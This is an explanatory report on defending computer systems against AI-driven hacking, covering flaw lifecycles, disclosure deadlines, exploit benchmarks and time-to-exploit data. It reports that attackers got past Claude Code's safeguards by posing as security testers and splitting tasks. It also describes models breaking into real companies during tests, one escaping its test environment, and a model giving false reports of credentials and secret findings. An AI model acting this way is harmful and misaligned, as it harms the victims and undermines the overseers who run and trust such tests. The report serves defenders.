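# Defending computer systems against AI-driven hacking

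## How does a software flaw become a break-in, and where can defenders intervene?

AI-driven hacking is the use of artificial intelligence, chiefly the large language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents, to find mistakes in software and use them to break into computer systems. The kinds of mistake and the defences are mostly old, but flaws are now being found much faster. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year. Attackers can use similar models. What a defender can do depends on how a flaw arises, who learns of it and when, and what an intruder does after getting in.

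### Basic terms

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to, such as log in without a password. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability.

Once a flaw becomes public, it normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Authorised organisations, often the software's own maker, assign the numbers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). A flaw can have a number even if no patch exists. Under the same rules, an insecure default setting should count as a vulnerability, but an administrator's own change to a well-documented setting should not, so a company's network can have a weakness that appears on no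 public list.

Many CVE entries also carry a severity score from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists the current bands: low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. It also states that the score is not a measure of risk, though people often read it as a measure of danger. NVD staff rate only a flaw's innate characteristics, not whether anyone is attacking it or how much harm an attack would do to a particular organisation. If the software's maker withholds all details of a flaw, the staff assume the worst and enter a 10.

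A score can also start too low. *Ransomware gangs have been exploiting Palo Alto GlobalProtect VPN flaw since June* (Markovic, 2026) describes a flaw in remote-access software that its maker, Palo Alto Networks, disclosed on 13 May 2026 and first rated medium. Attackers were trying to exploit it on customers' devices by 17 May. By early June the company's incident responders were investigating break-ins, some by gangs that encrypt a victim's files and demand a ransom. Defenders look for evidence of real attacks in a known exploited vulnerability (KEV) list, such as the one kept by the US agency CISA. NVD aims to analyse each flaw on CISA's list within one business day of its listing.

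A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public and patched but remains on systems where nobody has installed the patch.

### The life of one flaw

A hypothetical freight company runs a remote-access server, which employees use to reach the internal network from home. The company bought the software from a maker with several thousand such customers.

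| Date | Step | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2024 | Introduced: the maker ships a new version of the login code with a check missing | Use it as a zero-day, if he finds it |
| 2 February 2026 | Discovered: an outside researcher notices the missing check | The same |
| 4 February 2026 | Reported: the researcher tells the maker privately | The same |
| 20 March 2026 | Fixed: the maker's programmers finish a patch and start testing it | The same |
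| 14 April 2026 | Released: the maker publishes the patch, a warning to customers and a CVE number | Study the patch and use the flaw as an n-day |
| 12 May 2026 | Installed: the company applies the patch in its monthly maintenance | Nothing new at this company |

The flaw was in the product for 25 months before any customer could get a patch. The maker knew about it for the last 69 days of that time. After the patch came out, the freight company went 28 days without installing it.

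Zero-days have tended to attract fewer attackers than n-days. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites a study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched data from 11 million machines and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure. Those attacks had gone on for 312 days on average, and for 30 months in the longest case. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000-fold. The sample is small, though, and the study dates from 2012, when attackers had to find and exploit vulnerabilities by hand.

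Real flaws rarely have as complete a set of dates as the invented example. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined public records of 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98% of them and a patch date for 15.7%, but no date for when the maker was told about any of them. Patch installation dates are private to each organisation. Outsiders can therefore rarely measure the two intervals a defender would most like to shorten, which in the example were the maker's 69 days and the company's 28.

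Writing a patch and installing it are separate jobs, usually done by separate organisations. *Understanding CVD*, a guide from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of flaws, divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The software's maker receives reports, checks and ranks them (triage), and prepares the patch. The organisation that runs the software usually gets involved late, when it receives the public warning. It then decides which of its many pending fixes to install first, and installs them. A cloud provider that runs its own software does both jobs, and its customers may have nothing to install.

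Willis (2025) of Project Zero points out that a flaw is fixed for the user only when the update is on their device. The time between an update's release and its installation is called the patch gap. Willis also describes an earlier delay, the "upstream" patch gap, which arises because makers build their products partly from other suppliers' components. If the check had been missing from a supplier's component, the supplier could have finished its fix in March, and the maker of the freight company's product might still have needed weeks to build it in.

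### Coordinated disclosure and the 90-day convention

The researcher in the invented case told the maker about the flaw first and the public later. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed time, by convention about 90 days. If the patch comes early, publication usually follows about 45 days after the patch so that users have time to install it, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from the AI company Anthropic on its search for flaws in critical software.

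Researchers set deadlines because software makers were slow to fix flaws when they chose their own dates. Project Zero (2019) says its researchers let makers choose for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. With a 90-day deadline and a short grace period for makers who were nearly done, 95.5% of the flaws the team reported were fixed in time, by its own count as of July 2025. Some of that success may have come from delaying other fixes, since Project Zero concedes that some makers prioritized its reports over those without a deadline.

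One objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it helps attackers. Project Zero answered that such cases were few, that a typical report covered only one part of what a working attack needs, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found a flaw of their own. That answer depended on the effort needed to turn a report into an attack, which AI has reduced. Silvanovich now considers it a reasonable, though imperfect, model to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch is released.

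Disclosure policies are shortening the time that flaws are kept secret, because secrecy has become less useful. If one model can find a flaw, another probably can, and secrecy protects users only until an attacker finds it. Since 13 November 2026 Project Zero has published every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. It will cut this to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and Anthropic's announcement both allow only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

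Anthropic sets its deadlines by severity, whereas Silvanovich argues that severity affects only the harm a flaw can do, not whether attackers will find it. Anthropic will also hold back full technical details for 30 days after a patch is available. Project Zero used to do the same but stopped, arguing that attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once and that the delay gives users a false sense of secrecy. If Silvanovich is right about how fast attackers work, Anthropic's delay mainly keeps details from defenders, who have less time to study patches.

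In the invented example, the disclosure deadline determines whether the flaw's details come out before the patch is released or installed. A 30-day limit would have made them public on 6 March, 39 days before the patch, and a 60-day limit on 5 April, nine days before it. The 90-day limit falls on 5 May, after the patch but a week before the freight company installed it. Only Project Zero's old rule, which added 30 days after the release of a patch, would have delayed publication until after the installation, to 14 May. Project Zero is shortening its deadline so that makers will work faster, as they presumably would. It is doing so in stages because makers warned that a sudden cut would expose users and draw effort towards flaws with a deadline even if others were worse, and might lead some makers to stop trying.

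### From first access to damage

On 20 April, six days after the release, an intruder who has worked out what the patch changed gets into the freight company's server without a password. Installing the patch would have stopped him. Switching the server off until someone could install the patch would also have worked, but it would have locked out everyone who works from home. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, is a standard protection against stolen passwords, but it is less effective when the flaw is in the login system itself. The attackers in the Palo Alto Networks case bypassed it.

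Defenders cannot patch a zero-day flaw because no patch exists yet. *A Series of Unauthenticated Events* (Adair, 2026) describes an attack on an Ivanti remote-access server that its owner had kept fully up to date. From 3 October 2026, an intruder combined several flaws that had no patch to take complete control of the server. The owner needed defences that would work after the intruder first gained access.

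The intruder next tries to gain more privileges. On 22 April the freight company's intruder finds an administrator's password stored on the server. In the Ivanti case, the intruder or intruders took credentials stored on the device and used a compromised account to search the victim's central directory for administrators' passwords and the recovery keys of encrypted disks. Defenders can make this harder by giving each account and machine only the rights it needs, and by keeping passwords for privileged accounts off machines that face the internet.

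Between 27 April and 8 May the intruder moves from the remote-access server to the file server and then to the backup server, which security staff call lateral movement. A company can obstruct this by dividing its network into segments and allowing only the connections that people need for their work. It can also watch for unusual connections, such as a remote-access server logging in to a backup server, which it has little reason to do. Intruders can still be hard to spot. Markovic reports that the attackers in the Palo Alto Networks case explored their victims' networks with legitimate administration tools, and the security firm ReliaQuest warned that activity arriving through a company's own remote-access system can look like an employee working from home. In one break-in the attackers turned off protections on the machines that host the victim's virtual servers. They could then copy credentials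 from the host machines without being detected by the security software inside the virtual servers.

The freight company installs the patch on 12 May, too late to keep out the intruder, who now has working passwords and logs in like anyone else. On Saturday 16 May he copies the customer records to his own machine and encrypts the company's files. Alarms on large outgoing transfers might have interrupted the theft. Backups that the intruder could not reach would let the company restore its files, but would not undo the theft. The gangs in the Palo Alto Networks case targeted backup systems as well.

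Each of these protections fails in some circumstances, so defenders combine several different ones. This approach, called defence in depth, keeps the failure of one protection from giving the attacker everything.

### Five things a defender can change

Defenders include the makers of software as well as the organisations that run it. Between them they can change five things.

1. The number of flaws. Had the maker caught the missing check before March 2024, or built its login code so that a programmer could not leave the check out, there would have been nothing to find.
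2. The time to fix, here the 69 days from report to release. Only the maker can shorten it, though a researcher who sends a clear report and a proposed patch can help.
3. The time to install, here 28 days. This was in the company's hands. Installing the patch within five days would have kept out this intruder, but not one who had found the flaw a year earlier.
4. What a break-in can reach. Limited rights, a divided network and separate backups hold back an intruder whether he came in through a zero-day or an n-day. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logging for the same reason: they do not depend on any one patch arriving in time.
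5. The time to notice. The freight company had 26 days between the first access and the encryption of its files, and saw nothing. In the Ivanti case the security firm Volexity, which was monitoring the victim's network, began to investigate two days after the first exploitation. The intruder had deleted the evidence from the device's own logs, and Volexity reconstructed the attack from copies of its memory.

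## What have AI attackers been shown to do?

The freight company's intruder worked out what a patch had changed, wrote an exploit, found an administrator's password and moved from server to server. AI systems have now done each of these things, but the evidence is of three different kinds. Researchers test models on standard tasks, called benchmarks, which give exact scores but under artificial conditions. AI companies and security firms investigate real attacks by people who used AI, and often have to infer what the AI did. In 2026, several models also broke into real companies by accident while testers were measuring their hacking skills.

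### Benchmarks

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can demonstrate a known flaw, using 1,507 flaws that programmers had already fixed in 188 software projects. For each one, the model gets the unpatched source code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The graders run this input on the program before and after the patch, and count it only if the unpatched version crashes and the patched one does not, so a model gets no credit for triggering a different flaw. The paper cites an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

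The description gives the model a good idea of where the flaw is and what causes it, which reduces the searching needed in the main task. The researchers also had AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through many steps unaided, search 431 open-source projects without hints. The agents found 25 previously unknown flaws.

Anthropic points out in a discussion of such tests that a crash proves a flaw exists, but not that an attacker could do harm with it. Two benchmarks from May 2026 cover the next stage, building the exploit.

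*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to take control of the program, which it proves by reading a secret value that only unauthorised code could reach. A second AI reads the transcript to check whether the model used the intended flaw.

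*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on only 41 flaws, all in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and grades partial progress. It divides an exploit into 16 steps, from running the faulty line of code to running any code the attacker likes, and checks each step automatically. The model gets the patch, as an attacker studying an n-day would.

| Benchmark | Flaws | Best result in the first tests | Newest result |
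|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 | 22.0% (GPT-5, 2025) | Over 85% (2026) |
| ExploitGym | 898 | 17.5% (Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) | 48.5% (GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026) |
| ExploitBench | 41 | Full control on 18 flaws (Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) | Score of 0.780 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |

In 2025, the best CyberGym score without extended reasoning was 17.9%, by Claude Sonnet 4. The newest ExploitGym score is 48.5%, by GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI initially offers only to approved users (Radar Digital, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym*, 2026). It is comparable with the May figure only if the time limit was the same, because Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks well after two hours when researchers gave it six. LLM Stats (2026), a site that collects benchmark results, lists Fable 5's ExploitBench score of 0.780. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress,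 so this score doesn't necessarily mean full control in 78% of cases.

The ExploitGym runs in May also had standard protections switched off, such as the random placement of code and data in memory, which makes their locations hard for an attacker to predict. When the researchers switched these protections back on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview still solved 45 of the 157 it had solved before, and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. ExploitBench leaves the browser engine's protections on throughout. In May, GPT-5.5 was the only one of the eight publicly available models to gain full control there, and it did so on a single flaw.

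All three benchmarks give the model a known flaw. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) argue in *CyberGym-E2E* that existing tests miss the full cycle from discovery to repair, and they provide 920 flaws for testing it. CyberGym is also limited to errors in how programs handle memory, whereas many real break-ins use a logic error in a login check or a stolen password. The benchmarks don't require the model to choose a target, move across a network or avoid detection. On separate simulated networks, however, OpenAI's two newest models succeeded in every completed run, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

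The tests usually run without the safeguards that public users face. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any ExploitGym task, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before its first action. An attacker has to get around such filters or find a model without them.

In other ways, the scores understate what the models can do. Each model had one attempt per flaw, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Mythos Preview reached the secret value another 69 times, and GPT-5.5 another 90 times, through a flaw other than the one they had been given. ExploitGym counts these as failures, though such attacks would still have breached a real victim.

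### Attacks by people using AI

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that criminals and state-associated groups are using AI in real attacks. It draws on security analyses by AI companies. These companies can see how customers use their models, but they also sell those models, and some sell protection too.

**The espionage campaign of 2025.** In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers chose the targets and built the software that directed the model. They got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and splitting it into small tasks that looked harmless. The model then explored the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected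 passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six decision points per campaign, for instance to approve the move from exploring a system to attacking it.

Only a small number of the attacks succeeded. The model sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's account of the AI's role is probably reliable, because the company could see the group's sessions with the model, but it did not publish the technical traces that other investigators would need to check the attribution to China.

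Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the group believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit was a script that bypassed the second login step in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool, though an attacker still needed a valid username and password. Prominent cybercriminals were working together and planned to use it on many victims at once.

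GTIG inferred the AI's role from the script. The code had textbook formatting, detailed help menus and many explanatory comments, as if written for students. It also included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. GTIG has high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and build the exploit, but does not believe it was Google's own model, Gemini.

These traces are good evidence that AI wrote the script. They are weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person who had found it by hand and then asked a chatbot for the code would have left the same traces. GTIG also says that the flaw was a logic error, an exception that a programmer had wrongly written into the login check, and that language models are better at noticing such errors than older scanning tools, which mostly look for crashes. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that AI found the flaw. People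 planned the campaign and would have had to supply the passwords.

The attack probably failed or never started. GTIG alerted the tool's maker and thinks its own discovery may have prevented the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with the exploit's use.

**Autonomous attacks.** By September, GTIG was describing AI agents working inside a victim's systems. In one case from the second quarter of 2026, an attacker seeking money used several agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in under six hours. Press accounts differ on who first broke in. CyberInsider reports that the attacker did and then put the AI to work, while ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the agents also carried out the break-in.

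GTIG's next report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026), came out on 16 November. Mancini (2026), in *Google: "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived"*, quotes GTIG as saying that attackers now run AI systems that continuously scan software updates, work out what flaw each update fixed and build an attack for it, without human involvement. Mancini also reports that GTIG places the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack and at least one human operator is involved. The two descriptions are compatible if the AI gets from update to exploit alone while a person still chooses to attack and runs the wider operation.

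GTIG says attackers are already doing this, and bases the claim on incidents in recent months. Google has a commercial interest in the claim, which it published together with *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post promoting its own AI defence products. But the claim is fairly modest. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said the attacks use no groundbreaking methods and exploit unfixed problems, only much faster and on a larger scale.

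### Accidents

On 18 September 2026 Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, during a test of its hacking skills. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports the company's account, given in a statement by Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering. Gemini used public information and guessed login details to enter three websites that it mistook for part of the test. Google says that Gemini stopped once it had determined that the companies were real, and that it caused no damage. Google made sure the three companies knew, and changed its testing procedures with Irregular, the firm that ran the test.

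Irregular had built the exercise around a fictional company. It says that the company's name matched a real internet domain because of human error, and that some test environments had internet access they should not have had. Google therefore calls the episode "mistaken identity". Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) quotes Adkins as saying that "the model acted appropriately". Google does not count the case as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its makers' intentions, so it did not disclose the break-ins until the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

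According to the Journal, as relayed by Xinhua, Gemini broke into other people's websites in three runs, once by trying passwords until one worked and twice with login details it found in public code repositories. It didn't need a new flaw or an exploit. A limit on login attempts would have hindered the password guessing, and a second login step might have stopped all three break-ins.

Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed break-ins by their models before Google did. At the end of July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had hacked into three outside companies during tests without being detected. The week before, OpenAI had said that one of its systems had escaped a test environment and broken into another technology firm. Nobody had picked these victims for their weak security, so the cases are a useful supplement to the benchmarks. They still don't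 provide a success rate, because the companies have not disclosed how many real systems their models tried and failed to enter.

### Cost, scale and skill

In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 used an average of $34.55 of computing per flaw, or about $31,000 for all 898 flaws. It succeeded on 120 of them, so each working exploit cost roughly $260. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, puts the reward at $10,000 or more for a new exploit that uses an already known flaw to take full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine. That reward is for beating protections that ExploitGym had switched off, so the comparison overstates the AI's advantage. Even so, an attacker paying about $35 per attempt can afford to fail most of the time.

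This affects who gets attacked. An attacker who needs two weeks of skilled work for each victim will choose victims who can pay enough to justify it, and the freight company may not be among them. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI agent costs $35 per company and gets into only one in a hundred. A thousand attempts would cost $35,000 and produce ten break-ins, at $3,500 each. Small companies could then be worth attacking even with a tool that nearly always fails. The need for human work still limits the scale. In the espionage campaign, people had to approve the important steps and weed out the model's false reports, and a criminal still has to turn each break-in into money.

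The evidence is less clear on whether AI lets unskilled attackers do more. Bugcrowd writes that getting from a crash to full control typically takes years of specialised training, and a model can now supply part of that. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports GTIG's concern that weaker groups will benefit. But the best-documented attackers so far, a group that Anthropic links to a state and criminals whom GTIG calls prominent, were hardly beginners. In its May report, GTIG also described a North Korean group that sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits, building up a stock of exploits that it could hardly have managed by hand. These cases show experienced attackers getting more done, but they are little evidence of what a novice could do.

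That may be changing. The group in the 2025 campaign built the software that directed its model, but attackers can now use ready-made AI frameworks for penetration testing, the authorised break-ins that companies commission to find their own weaknesses. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns of intrusions at machine speed by attackers who use these frameworks.

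## How long do defenders have before a flaw is exploited?

As far as anyone can tell, attackers never exploit most flaws. They exploit a few within days of the patch's release, and some before a patch exists. The days after a patch is released are dangerous because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, and AI has made that easier.

### What a patch gives away

Anyone who has both the old and new versions of a program can compare them and work out what flaw was fixed. An attacker who spotted the new check in the freight company's login code would know he could get into any server without the patch.

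Comparing software before and after an update to find the flaw it fixes used to need a specialist. Commercial software usually reaches customers as machine code, which is hard for people to read, and one update can mix a security fix with hundreds of unrelated changes. A language model can quickly pick out the changes that look like security fixes. The maker's public warning helps, since it normally names the affected product and the type of flaw.

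*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) on 30 September, raises the possibility that attackers now find it easier to have AI compare software versions and read patches than to discover zero-days. By mid-November, GTIG was saying that attackers already do this. Dontje and Younan of Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence unit, also write in *There's only so much code* (2026) that AI lets attackers read patches faster.

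Open-source projects have a further problem because anyone can read their code, including changes that are not yet in a release. Maintainers often add a fix to the public code days or weeks before they publish a release containing it. Most users install only releases, so attackers can study the fix before most users can install it. Suppose the freight company's server software had been open source, and its developers had added the finished fix to the public code on 20 March. An attacker watching the project would have had 25 days before the release and 53 days before the company installed it.

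A project can avoid most of the gap between publishing a code change and releasing the fix by preparing the fix in private and publishing both together. This requires people who can keep the flaw secret and have time to do the work. Dontje and Younan say that some projects have such a group, while others share the problem with the whole community to get immediate help. Sharing it openly may produce a fix sooner, but it also lets attackers read about the flaw. Companies that build the component into their own products then add the "upstream" patch gap that Willis described, which is the delay before they include the fix.

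### Why the published figures differ

Time to exploit is the time from a vulnerability's public disclosure, or its patch, to its first known use in an attack. Published figures for it can differ by a factor of several hundred. Hive Pro's *Annual Vulnerability Intelligence Report 2025* cites a 2024 median of four hours from a project called Zero Day Clock. VulnCheck, a firm that keeps a larger list of exploited flaws than CISA's, gives a median of 120 days for 2025. Attackers did not slow down that much in a year, so most of the difference must come from what the two projects measure.

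Estimates of how long defenders have depend partly on the starting date. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, counts from the patch's release. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counts from the date the CVE entry appears, as a rough guide to when defenders learn of the flaw. These dates can be far apart. In an older Mandiant analysis published by Google Cloud, the average gap between disclosure and patch was about nine days, and for one Windows flaw it was five months.

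The end point varies too. In its annual figures, the security firm Rapid7 (2026) measures up to the date CISA adds the flaw to its list of exploited flaws, which can be well after the first attack. The type of average also makes a large difference. Rapid7's median is 5 days, but its mean is 28.5 because a few flaws took a long time to reach the list.

Zero-days also make the average time to exploit harder to interpret, because they count as negative values. A flaw that attackers use ten days before its patch has a time to exploit of minus ten days. Suppose attackers first used two flaws 60 and 10 days before the patch, and three others 2, 5 and 28 days after it. The mean is minus 7 days and the median is 2. Without the two zero-days, the mean is almost 12. All three figures are correct, but only the last describes how long defenders had to install a patch.

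| Series | Clock starts | Flaws counted | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2025 | Release of the patch | Exploited flaws, including zero-days | Mean of −7 days |
| VulnCheck, January to June 2026 | Publication of the CVE entry | 495 flaws of any age with newly found evidence of exploitation | Median of 80 days |
| Rapid7, July to September 2026 | Public disclosure | 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity | Mean of 3 days |

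Mandiant estimates that the average time from a patch's release to the flaw's exploitation is minus seven days. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes this to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch is out. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier averages as 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. An average that includes zero-days is a poor guide to how fast a company must patch. The 2023 average was plus five days, but Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 97 of the 138 flaws behind that figure were zero-days.

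The other 41 flaws of 2023 were n-days, which are more useful for planning. According to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, attackers exploited 12% of them within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Some defenders therefore had only days to respond, even before today's AI models existed.

**VulnCheck.** The median in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) is much longer because the firm includes old flaws when evidence of their exploitation first appears. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck concludes that attackers are getting faster, but its counts are more informative than the median.

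| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (12 months) | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day the CVE entry appeared | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| All | 884 | 495 |

The share of flaws exploited by the end of the first month hardly changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026 (the sum of the first two rows). The median fell mainly because fewer of the flaws were more than a year old. But exploitation within the first month shifted later. In only six months of 2026, attackers used 75 flaws between one and 31 days after publication, almost as many as in all of 2025, while the share exploited by publication day fell. This would be expected if more attackers were working from published information.

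The mix of products also affects these figures. A third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were in systems for managing website content, many of them in WordPress add-ons. Because the median depends so heavily on website add-ons, it is a poor planning guide for a company worried about its remote-access server.

Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports Rapid7's newest quarterly figures. The 71% is a share of the flaws that attackers used, not of all flaws. Rapid7 also counted only serious flaws, and 34 of the 43 required neither a login nor any action by a user, so attackers had good reason to exploit them quickly.

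### Google's study and the BeyondTrust case

Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives the main figures from GTIG's September study, which covers January 2025 to August 2026. The number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by two thirds, from about 11 to about 18.

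GTIG attributes the increase to the fast use of selected high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*). GTIG rates a flaw as high-risk if attackers can exploit it reliably and on a large scale, with a direct effect on security and no major obstacle. Attackers used 28 such flaws in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, a fourfold increase in the monthly rate.

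The figures mostly support GTIG's explanation. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. If those averages cover the same flaws as the totals, n-days rose from about 3 a month to between 6 and 7, and accounted for a little over half of the increase. But zero-days also rose by more than a third, and they still make up most of the flaws on GTIG's list.

The study is less conclusive about why attackers are using n-days faster. GTIG says only that AI may be helping them. Better detection could also explain part of the rise, as could the fact that attackers had twice as many new flaws to choose from by August.

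GTIG's main example is a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, whose products let support staff and administrators control other computers remotely. The flaw, CVE-2026-1731, allowed anyone who could reach the server to run commands on it without logging in. An AI research agent from Hacktron AI found the flaw. BeyondTrust announced patches on 6 February 2026, according to Foulger and Jones (2026) of the security firm Darktrace.

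GTIG saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure on 6 February, and five more groups within seven days. The attackers gained further privileges, stole data and installed other malicious software, including programs that mine cryptocurrency on victims' computers. CISA's alert adding the flaw to its list is dated 13 February, the last of those seven days.

A company that took five days to install the patch would have been too late to stop the first group, but might have escaped some of the others. A company that took 28 days, as the freight company did, would have given all six groups at least three weeks to find its server. Waiting for CISA's list before starting work would have given the first group a lead of at least three days. The timing was similar for the Palo Alto Networks flaw, which attackers tried to use against customers four days after disclosure.

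Time to exploit in this case is four days at most, because the measure stops at the first known attack. The danger to any one customer depends on when an attacker targets it, and an attack became more likely with each new group that exploited the flaw. A company that hasn't patched within that time can therefore still reduce its risk by patching immediately instead of waiting for its monthly maintenance.

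The case shows that an AI agent can find flaws that attackers want, and that publishing a patch can start a race to exploit them. It is weaker evidence that AI made the attackers faster. A flaw that gives control of an internet-facing server without a password would have attracted them quickly anyway, and Mandiant's figures for 2023 include many n-days that attackers exploited within a week.

### How many flaws do attackers use?

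BeyondTrust's flaw was unusual in being exploited at all. GTIG found that attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck's comparable figure is 1.4%, largely because it lists more flaws as exploited. It added 884 for 2025, while GTIG counted 127. VulnCheck also includes old flaws that it newly lists as exploited, but divides the total by only the number of CVE entries published in the same months.

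Attackers seem to exploit flaws discovered by AI about as often as other flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported on 29 July that VulnCheck had confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3%. VulnCheck considers this roughly the rate for all flaws and argues that AI-discovered flaws are not inherently more likely to attract attackers.

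The two percentages are not quite comparable. The overall 1.4% includes attacks on old flaws, and it falls to about 1% when flaws more than a year old are excluded. With only 14 cases among the AI-found flaws, the difference from either figure means little. AI-found flaws may also be more attractive to attackers. In GTIG's data, half of the flaws it identified as likely found by AI let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. GTIG thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at important systems.

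In October, Cisco Talos reached a conclusion similar to VulnCheck's. Rosendahl (2026) reports in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* that the number of CVE entries had increased by 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws had increased by 37%. The list had already grown by 30% the year before, so Rosendahl sees less of a break with the past than the number of new flaws suggests. About a third of the additions were flaws from 2025 or earlier, which he blames on slow patching.

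Microsoft's monthly security updates are a more extreme example. They covered about 100 flaws a month before June 2026, but 975 in September, three of which attackers had exploited. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports 1,415 flaws for October, one of them known to be exploited. Talos published the October count on 13 October, the day Microsoft released the patches, so it excludes any attacks that began afterward. The count is good evidence against a large number of zero-days in Microsoft products, but it doesn't show whether attackers later used the patches to work out how to exploit the flaws.

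Rapid7's Christiaan Beek, quoted by Pogorelec, says AI-driven discovery of flaws has exploded but a matching rise in exploitation "hasn't materialized". Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked mentioned AI as a working part of an attack. That figure may understate how often attackers use AI, since investigators can rarely see what an attacker used to write an exploit.

These findings are compatible with GTIG's. The share of flaws that attackers use is falling because discovery has grown so fast, but the number they use is rising on all three lists. VulnCheck counted 10% more in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, when the number of CVE entries grew by 45%. The low percentage offers defenders some reassurance when they decide which flaws to leave for later. But the amount of urgent patching they have to do depends on how many flaws are under attack and how well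 they can identify them.

### How many flaws were there in 2026?

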